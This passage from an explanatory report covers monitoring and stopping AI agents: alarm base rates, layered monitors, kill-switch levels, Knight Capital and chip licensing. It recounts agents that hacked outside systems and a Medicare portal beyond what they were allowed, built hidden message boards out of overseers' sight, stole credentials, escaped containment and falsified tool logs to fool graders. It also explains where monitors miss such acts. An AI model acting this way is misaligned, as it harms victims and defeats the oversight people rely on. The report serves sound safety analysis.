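User reports need almost no computing, and they can uncover problems that no monitor was designed to look for. But they arrive after the harm, and only from people who notice it and mind. Customers who receive refunds they didn't deserve are unlikely to complain, so the shop could read every complaint and never learn that its agent had started giving them.

### Why most alarms are false

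Because serious misbehaviour is rare, an alarm is much less informative than the monitor's accuracy suggests. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a week and the agents do something seriously wrong in 10 of them. Its monitor catches 80% of bad sessions and falsely flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 8 of the 10 bad sessions and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its roughly 1,008 alarms are correct.

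In general, if a share $b$ of sessions is bad, and the monitor has recall $q$ and false alarm rate $f$, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{bq}{bq + (1-b)f}$$

In a laboratory test where half of the sessions are bad ($b = 0.5$), 99.9% of this monitor's alarms would be true. The monitor is equally good in use, but a smaller share of its alarms are true because $b$ is 0.00001.

A better monitor could solve this in principle, but for half of its alarms to be true at the same recall, it could flag no more than one harmless session in 125,000. To be 95% sure that it met this standard, engineers would have to run it on about 375,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

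It is easier to add a second, more thorough monitor that checks only what the first one flagged. Suppose the second monitor has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Sessions | Bad | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 8 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by both | 7 | 10 |

About 17 alarms remain, of which 7 are true. If staff need half an hour for each alarm, the work falls from 504 hours a week to less than nine. Privacy also improves, because staff read the records of 10 innocent sessions instead of 1,000. Even if the second monitor uses 100 times as much computing per session as the first, it adds only about 10% to the computing required, because it examines about one session in a thousand.

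This lowers recall, and about three of the 10 bad sessions now go unnoticed. Two of those never reached the second monitor, so improving that monitor would not catch them. The company could make the first monitor more sensitive, but if that raised its recall to 95% and its false alarm rate to 1%, the two monitors together would produce eight or nine true alarms and about 100 false ones.

In real use, nobody knows how many bad sessions a monitor has missed. Staff who read 1,000 unflagged sessions at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding one. Developers therefore have to test monitors on bad sessions they already know about. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists recorded incidents, simulated attacks and attempts to defeat the monitors, alongside audits of current traffic. Developers can then estimate recall for the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody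 has already seen or thought of.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

The figure of 17 alarms is right only if the second monitor's false alarm rate is the same for the sessions it receives as for sessions in general. The rate is often higher, because the first monitor passes on the harmless sessions that look most suspicious, such as a security engineer testing the company's own defences, and the second monitor may well wrongly flag these too. If it flags 20% of them instead of 1%, staff receive 200 false alarms along with the 7 true ones.

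Shared mistakes also matter when a company runs two monitors side by side and responds if either raises an alarm. Suppose one monitor misses 20% of bad sessions and the other misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, only 2% of bad sessions get past both. If the weaker monitor misses every bad session that the better one misses, 10% get past both, so adding the weaker monitor doesn't increase the share of bad sessions caught.

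Real monitors do repeat their mistakes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of them every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never, so on average it caught at least 23% of the attacks per run. Even at that minimum rate, only about three attacks would have escaped all ten runs if the misses had been random. The 20 that did escape must have had something that the monitoring consistently failed to detect, so an eleventh run would probably not have helped. The attacks were built to be hard to spot, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch.

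Monitors work better together when they check different things. A model that reads an agent's reasoning and a program that counts the agent's network connections are less likely to make the same mistake than two models that read the same text. The second monitor should also be able to raise an alarm without waiting for the first.

### OpenAI's alarm procedure

OpenAI adopted a system of this staged kind after the Hugging Face incident, and described it on August 18, 2026:

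1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass on anything suspicious.
2. Automated investigators, each more sophisticated and costly than the one before, examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system brings the activity to light.
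3. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Checking every token creates many chances for false alarms. A detector that averaged one false alarm per million tokens would flag 63% of harmless million-token sessions. The later stages therefore do most of the filtering to determine what deserves a person's attention. By October, the automated part had four layers: the detectors, a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

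The last step sensibly requires staff to pause an agent after an alarm unless they have evidence that the alarm is false. With 7 true alarms among 17, pausing is the better choice unless a needless pause does more than about 70% as much harm as a real failure. In an internal test, a needless pause delays the work by a few hours.

The two half-hour targets run one after the other, so an agent could continue for an hour after the system first flagged its behaviour, even if everyone met them. That can be too long. On July 11, agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose its internal settings, and 26 minutes later they had posted working credentials where hundreds of other agents could use them. The procedure also relies on people to answer the page and carry out the pause. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responded, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident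 and the road ahead* (2026) describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases as the eventual goal.

The company requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools, because that model might be capable of hacking.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it watches, though this varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a company spokesperson as saying that the figure covers internal research and that customers won't pay for it. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors, so the increase across the whole company could be anywhere from trivial to nearly 20%. Even the full 20% looks small beside the damage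 that a serious failure could do, but a company in a close race might still be tempted to save the money.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The July attack was hardly a surprise out of nowhere. OpenAI had received several warnings, and its staff had acted on some of them.

In May, agents in training found that they could leave notes for each other in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. The company had meant to keep most of these agents apart. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using Artifactory this way and also saw forbidden internet access, but what it saw apparently never reached the people who would have to act on it.

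On June 27 a security tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's August technical report, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

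The right decision was harder to make at the time than it seems in hindsight, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, and most of what sets off a security tool there is harmless. The responders had to tell whether the agents were attacking the practice target or OpenAI's own systems, and they had evidence that the agents were attacking OpenAI's systems.

The next alarm came on July 5, after heavy use by agents had made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and plugins that could run commands. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the weakness to Artifactory's maker. They handled the break-in competently, but the leaders of the response either did not know about the message board or did not understand the significance of agents cooperating and sharing what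 they learned. The hacking tests resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face noticed it and published an account on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's security tool raised the decisive alarm at 12:03 UTC on July 19, eight days after the attack began, because of unusual activity involving Artifactory's credentials. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the security tool itself, and at 16:50 an agent was still taking control of part of the test environment. If responders had stopped every ExploitGym run within half an hour of the alarm, they would probably have prevented both.

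On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again after finding some of its credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced some of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym that day and announced its involvement on July 21, but it did not stop all training and use of the main model until July 25.

Oversight failed here mainly because people did not stop the problem in time. People at OpenAI noticed something wrong in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, and a better detector would not have changed what they decided to do. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a warning, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a run.

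### Where nobody was looking

OpenAI already had monitors reading chains of thought in many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations where the attack took place. Other safeguards were also reduced in those evaluations, so the agents had the fewest protections where OpenAI was deliberately encouraging them to break into things.

One missing protection was auto-review. In auto-review, a second model examines an agent's riskier tool calls before they run and either blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI later applied it to some of the recorded sessions and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Checking actions before they run has a clear advantage over raising an alarm afterwards, although it slows the agent down.

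OpenAI also found that its present chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents began their new message board on July 8, more than two days before the breach, and wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it had already studied closely, and it had used what it learned to improve their recall for this kind of behaviour when it reviewed old records. If the deployed monitors were improved in the same way, they will do better on this incident than on the next one. The finding also does not show how staff would have responded to the page. On June 27 staff received an alert and let the test continue, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the new detectors.

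OpenAI reviewed one training run that had contributed to the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. A chart of the total would have shown nothing unusual, so monitors need to track severity as well as frequency.

### METR's independent check

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company analysing about 1,300 session records and more than 70,000 messages and files for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

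The researchers found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. Setting the messages aside, less than 5% of what remained in the part of Artifactory that held the board seemed to come from ordinary use. A program that compared this traffic with a normal day's would have detected a large difference without interpreting the messages.

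The two reports disagree about how reliable the records are, though they may be referring to different logs. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's report estimates that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the session records. The agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. In one test, an agent's record shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The researchers found only falsified entries that were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

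This matters for any monitor that relies on the record of tool actions. The agents' reasoning was more reliable evidence, since they seemed to make no effort to disguise it. They were trying to fool the program that scored the test, and apparently acted as if it would not read their reasoning. A monitor that compares the reasoning with the recorded actions has a good chance of catching this kind of forgery, and a separate record that the agent cannot alter would be safer still.

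The investigation also provides some evidence of how well automated investigators work. Because the records were so long, the researchers had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first had been too harsh. The researchers found no sign of deliberate lying, but both investigators, which were built on the same model, had played down the deception.

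The work used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per session record. At that rate, investigating all 1,008 alarms in the earlier example would cost about $300,000 a week, and the last 17 about $5,000. These records were unusually long, so investigating an ordinary alarm should cost much less.

Only OpenAI's own account supports the claim that its new monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. METR's report can't confirm the claim because METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies.

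### The pauses in training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened the test environments and extended the monitoring. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

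The company lost time and money through these pauses, but they were easier than most shutdowns because no customer depended on a model still in training.

On September 20 an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training again, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By late October, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company was resuming its most advanced training behind stronger barriers. Before resuming, it had its strongest models attack those barriers, and they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI could fix the weaknesses they found, but they may have missed others,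 so monitoring has to cover the case in which the barriers fail again.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, discovered the attack itself. Other victims may notice nothing and depend on the developer to tell them.

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access.

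Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a search of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10, it emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, at an address the public can use to report security problems. The agency's security team opened the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about the breach nine days after the email.

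| Step | Days |
| --- | --- |
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | up to 54 |
| From the record to the email | at least 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |

According to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

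The first delay is the easiest to excuse because OpenAI could not report what it had not found, although monitoring at the time might have found it within an hour. The second is much harder to defend because, for at least 29 of the 88 days between the breach and the agency's check, OpenAI knew about the weakness and the agency did not. The weakness still existed when the agency checked, so anyone else who discovered it in that time could also have used it.

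Late disclosure also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how often such incidents happen. In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, which the company had not disclosed. If the public learns only of the cases that victims or journalists discover, it will underestimate the chance of failure, and so will any government that relies on public reports to decide how much oversight to require.

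A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. Services Australia has a security centre that is open 24 hours a day, and phoning it when the email was sent could have saved several of the last nine days.

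## Technical means of stopping a system

Once an alarm reaches someone with the authority to act, that person needs a kill switch, meaning any mechanism that can stop the system quickly. In a factory, it may be one big lever. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, says in the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?* that for AI it is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

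The refund agent depends on computers run by several companies, so no single switch shuts down the whole system. Its program runs on a computer that the shop rents from a cloud company and sends each customer's message to a model on the AI developer's servers, perhaps in several data centres. The model's answer may lead the program to send a request to a payment company. Switching off the shop's computer stops the agent, but the same model continues to serve thousands of other businesses. If the developer switches off one of its servers, another probably takes over and the agent keeps running.

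### Where to intervene

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a CSET guide for policymakers, explains that people can build kill switches at many levels, from the chips and buildings that run a model to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has its own owner, who may not be the company that developed the system. Stops at the same level can be narrow or broad. For instance, a network administrator can block one address or disconnect many. The table shows typical arrangements.

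| Level | Who usually controls it | What a stop halts | What else it disrupts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Company running the agent | One action, such as one refund | Very little |
| Session | Company running the agent | One conversation or job | That user's unfinished work |
| Agent | Company running the agent | All of the agent's sessions | Everyone who uses the agent |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them, such as a payment company | The agent's access to one outside system | Other programs that share the credentials |
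| Network | Network administrator, cloud company or internet provider | Traffic to and from the agent | Other programs on the same connection |
| Model service | AI developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Everything that relies on that service | All the customers' products |
| Chip | Data-centre operator | Whatever is running on the chip | Other jobs that need the chip |
| Data centre | Its operator, or the electricity company from outside | Everything in the building | Every other customer there |

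The best first step with the refund agent is probably to revoke its payment credentials. It could then still answer questions about kettles but could no longer give money away. It may keep promising refunds, so the shop would also have to correct those messages.

People can revoke only the credentials they know about. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), notes that agents have already acquired and used passwords and accounts unknown to their operators. Cutting off an agent's internet access from outside has a similar weakness, because it may require many private companies to act, and it fails if they miss even one connection.

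*The Law of Stop* (2026) adds the channel through which agents communicate with each other. In OpenAI's case, this was a software repository that its agents had turned into a message board. Closing such a channel can break up a group without stopping its members, but the effect may not last. OpenAI's agents, for example, built a second board within days.

A developer can stop a model at the service level by refusing requests from everyone, or from only some users if it can tell them apart. In June 2026, a US order for Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models became in effect a global shutdown because the company had no way to check nationalities at scale, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

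Cutting a data centre's grid connection does not always stop the machines inside. Colgan and colleagues report two recent cases in which data centres lost the connection and kept running on backup power. The operator can switch machines off from inside, so an outside cut matters mainly when the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. An outside cut also disrupts everyone else in the building.

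Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking, before ordering a stop, where the incident is coming from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Most of these questions are much easier to answer in advance. A shop could keep a one-page list of its agent's credentials, with the phone number of whoever can revoke each one. Somebody has to update the list if the agent starts using new tools.

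### Slowing, pausing and shutting down

Throttling makes a system do less per hour. A shop that caps its agent at 10 refunds an hour limits its losses while someone investigates, although the agent still retains the bad lesson. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can also limit the number of people who use a model or the number of applications that run on it.

A pause stops an agent's work but keeps its place so it can continue later, which is useful when an alarm may be false. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) tested a pause that lasts until a person approves the next step, along with a hard stop, a spending limit, and a "pattern breaker" that interrupts an agent caught in a loop. Pausing can also disrupt a task. If an AI agent is paused halfway through booking a hotel room, the hotel may sell the room to somebody else.

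Shutdown ends the running program and erases anything it had not saved, which can include evidence of what went wrong. Saved files remain, so a self-modifying agent that restarts from the same memory will still have the bad lessons it learned. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish taking a model off the market, cutting power to its machines, and decommissioning it, which can mean destroying the model and its data. Destruction is the most final option, but it rules out later study, so it makes sense only after an investigation or when thieves might otherwise get the model.

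None of these measures deals with half-finished work by itself. Suppose an AI travel agent has bought a customer's flight but not booked the hotel. A hard stop leaves the customer with a flight and no hotel room. A soft stop lets the agent finish its current jobs but gives it no new ones. That is better if the agent has merely become bad at comparing prices, but much worse if it is sending customers' card numbers to a stranger.

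Neither kind of stop reverses every action an agent has taken. If the agent has told a bank to pay an invoice on Friday, halting the agent on Wednesday will not cancel the payment. Rolling back the agent would not remove the charge for the flight from the customer's card. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore combines rolling back to an earlier checkpoint with taking a compensating action, where one exists, for each effect the agent has already had. An airline may refund the ticket. The company cannot unsend an email, but it can send a correction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls the environment where the agent runs responsible for both halting the agent and reversing its effects there.

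Commercial products already offer some of these choices. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a switch that can halt a request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account, with either a soft or a hard stop. It acts on an agent's credentials as well as its network traffic. Axios quotes the company as saying that the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This is hard to accept in general, because an agent might hold a stolen credential that the product has no record of. MuleSoft also advertises a command that restores an agent to its exact prior state. This is convenient after a false alarm, but if a self-modifying agent did misbehave, the command also restores whatever made it do so.

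### Design principles from industrial safety

Refineries and chemical plants have separate safety systems that halt a process when conditions become dangerous. Engineers keep these systems independent of the ordinary controls, so that one fault can't disable both. For AI, the *Singapore Consensus* recommends stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent cannot tamper with. An instruction in the prompt to stop when asked does not meet this standard, because the agent has to read the instruction and follow it. (Whether a system will try to prevent a stop is a separate question.)

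Everything the stop switch needs to work has to be independent of the agent. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own security tool. An operator who can stop an agent only through the office chat program has a similar problem if the agent can change accounts in that program or has crashed it. A second route that shares no password, network or server with the agent would still work.

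A stop mechanism should also leave the system safe if the mechanism itself fails. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the magnets release the rods, which fall into the core and end the chain reaction. Hemingway recommends the same approach, which engineers call failing closed, for agents. If an agent checks a database for a stop order before each action and the database doesn't respond, the agent should stop. Credentials that expire every hour work similarly, because the agent loses access unless somebody renews them.

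Stopping a system is not always safe. An agent that moves patient records from one database to another might delete each old record before it has finished writing the new one, and stopping it at that moment would lose the record. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", and *The Law of Stop* points out that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on where people stopped it and what they preserved. If the developer made the records agent write and check each new record before deleting the old one, a stop would at worst leave two copies.

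People also have to rehearse stopping the system. In *Mandatory kill switch for AI*, Wallis (2026) compares a kill switch with an electrician's off switch, which nobody trusts until they have seen it work. A rehearsal can show that the person on duty lacks the right password, or that 20 of an agent's 500 copies never received the order. It should also cover the return to normal operation. In October 2011 the American broker Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster exercise. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

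### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Ten months later, Knight had a much larger failure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). No AI was involved, but the case is an unusually well documented example of people trying to stop a fast automated system.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that stopped it when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

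In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician forgot the eighth, and nobody checked. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had formerly activated Power Peg. When the market opened at 9:30 on August 1, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which had no working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million.

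From 8:01 that morning, a Knight system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, sounded no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Most importantly, nothing connected the limit to the router. Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit would probably have acted within seconds. Knight already had such stops for some of another group's trading strategies.

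Instead, technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The rollback looked sensible, but the old code no longer matched the incoming orders. Restoring only part of a system caused the same problem in the earlier discussion of robots and their memory formats.

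Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whatever the cause was. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to do that. Stopping first and diagnosing afterwards makes even more sense for a self-modifying agent, because the fault may be in a lesson or script that no engineer has seen.

### A time budget

An emergency stop works only if people can complete every step before serious harm occurs:

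$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The first three terms are the times needed to notice the problem, decide to act and stop the system. The last is the time from the start of the failure to serious harm. In the model used earlier to weigh benefits against losses, the chance $r$ of stopping a failure in time is the share of failures for which this inequality holds. Average times can therefore be misleading. A team that usually responds in five minutes but takes three hours on one night in ten will miss about a tenth of the failures that cause serious harm within an hour.

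Knight lost about $10 million per minute on average. If the loss had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have reduced it to roughly $50 million. OpenAI's half-hour limit for ruling out a false alarm would have allowed a loss of some $300 million, not counting the time taken to notice the problem. Half an hour may be reasonable for a research model, but it is far too long for a trading program.

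Companies often overlook the delay between deciding to stop a system and the system actually stopping. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's essay, multiplies this delay by the rate of harm to get the minimum loss from an incident. Suppose the copies of a shop's refund agent wrongly issue 20 refunds a minute, worth $50 each. If a stop order takes 10 minutes to take effect, the shop loses $10,000 after deciding to act. A rehearsal is the simplest way to measure the delay.

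Speed matters even more when the harm grows by itself. If the number of computers an agent controls doubles every 10 minutes, stopping it after 30 minutes instead of 60 leaves it with one eighth as many.

When serious harm can occur within seconds, a person can't decide in time to stop the system. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for rapid failures and manual ones for cases that need careful thought or that the automatic rules miss. A company can also combine the two by having a program pause the agent at once and a person then decide whether to shut it down. The pause does little harm if the alarm is false. If even an automatic pause would be too slow, the agent has to get approval before it acts.

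Outsiders face a longer delay. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, warns that a developer who notices a serious problem in another developer's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. A shared list of emergency contacts would cost almost nothing and could save most of that time.

### Copies, published weights and dependence

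Stopping a system in one place does not stop copies elsewhere. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local switch is probably trivial to build, since "you literally unplug a cable", but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. He thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

A one-terabyte file of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the places that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have trained the original. If there are 20 copies and searchers have a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance that they find all 20 is only 36%. If an agent can set up new copies faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, switching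 off machines is unlikely to stop it.

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run a copy, as Lawfare explains, so a developer can't withdraw weights that it has published. Private licences can create the same problem on a smaller scale. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a firm adapts a licensed model for hacking and runs it on rented machines. The contract limits what the firm may build but gives the original developer no way to switch the result off. In practice, a developer can be sure of keeping control of a model only until it publishes the weights, so testing before publication deserves more effort than testing before an update that the developer could withdraw.

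Even a successful shutdown does harm when people depend on the system. O'Brien and colleagues mention two early systems that were withdrawn quickly. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Hardly anybody had come to rely on them by then. A hospital that has used a model for two years to sort emergency patients needs a substitute ready. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. The plan should include regular practice in working without the model.

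A developer could also cut off everyone except a short list of essential customers. This would spare the hospital, but attackers could still get in by breaking into the accounts of customers on the list. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company considers such a list and rejects it for this reason.

### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers want to build an off switch into the chips that run advanced models. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid "operating license", according to Axios. Another proposal from that year, reported in HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, would give each chip a small second processor holding a cryptographic certificate that a regulator might have to renew periodically. A chip might also disable itself if someone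 tampered with it.

A regulator can use a secret key to sign a message that permits a particular chip to run until a set date, such as March 31. The chip can check the signature but cannot forge one. It stops unless a new message arrives by that date, so nobody has to find or reach a system that has gone wrong in order to shut it down.

The length of the licence sets the longest time a stop can take. With a three-month licence, a chip could run for almost three months after the regulator decided to stop it, which is too slow for an emergency. Nitzberg suggests to Hall a signal that must arrive every minute. This is fast enough for many emergencies, but lost messages would stop chips by accident. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and one message in a million is lost, a chip will stop about every 10 minutes. Letting each chip miss three messages before it stops would nearly eliminate these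 accidental stops but make shutdown slightly slower. If the computer that sends the messages broke down for an hour, every chip would still stop.

A less drastic method is to limit the connections between chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists such limits among its controls for data centres, alongside kill switches on the chips. Slow connections would make it hard to train a large model across thousands of chips, but would do less to stop small models that fit on a few chips.

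The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) objects that such controls would be expensive, make American chips less competitive and raise the price of computing worldwide. It also argues that customers at home and abroad would fear that the US government could shut down their computers on its own, and that American politicians would be outraged if another country did this to them. The objection about distrust is strong, because buyers who distrust the switch will look for chips without one, and the switch works only if nearly all advanced chips have it. Requiring signatures from three of five countries for each renewal would partly address this. No single country could then stop the chips, but any three could by refusing to sign.

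Someone could keep a dangerous system running by stealing the signing keys, or shut down hospitals and banks by blocking license renewals. Versions of the technology exist, but Axios reports that they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. The scheme also wouldn't cover most chips already in use. Licensed chips therefore can't deal with an emergency today, but they could become a useful last resort over many years.

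### Containment or a switch

Critics think the search for a switch distracts from better protection. Smith (2026) writes in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, "The kill switch is dead. Containment isn't." Containment means restricting beforehand what a system can reach, for example by giving it few credentials and no open internet access. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that talk of a single switch oversimplifies a web of connected technologies. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers have left it unclear what a switch would shut off and when that would be justified. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that requiring a switch would itself lead to disaster. A single master switch for all AI systems would be an attractive target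 for attackers. That is a good reason not to build one, but a much weaker objection to many small switches with different owners.

The Hugging Face attack partly supports the preference for containment, since a barrier that held would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face. But the barriers failed, and a prompt stop on July 19 would probably have prevented some of the thefts from OpenAI. A company with good containment still needs a way to limit the damage when containment fails.

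Suppose containment holds in 90% of failures, and a stop works in time in half of the rest. Then 5% of failures do their full damage, instead of 10%. The stop adds less protection if one event can defeat both, as when an agent steals a password that controls them. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that a kill switch is an "ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and that companies must decide in advance when to use them. On that view, the disagreement is largely about the name, because isolating a system is a form of containment.

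Companies may not use a switch even if they have one. Vermeer says that the incentives are "just not aligned", since shutting a system down costs money and helps competitors. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* likewise argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. Narrow stops reduce this problem but don't remove it. For example, a shop that can suspend refunds without closing the rest of its customer service loses little by acting on a doubtful alarm. If it had to close the whole service, it would be tempted to wait until somebody was sure.

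## Whether a system will let itself be stopped or corrected

Off switches, revoked credentials and licensed chips all work better if the system doesn't try to get around them. Unlike a spreadsheet, which contains no representation of an off switch, a capable agent may be able to work out that people could stop it, and may have tools that could prevent this. Whether it uses them depends on how its training has led it to choose.

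### Why staying on helps with almost any goal

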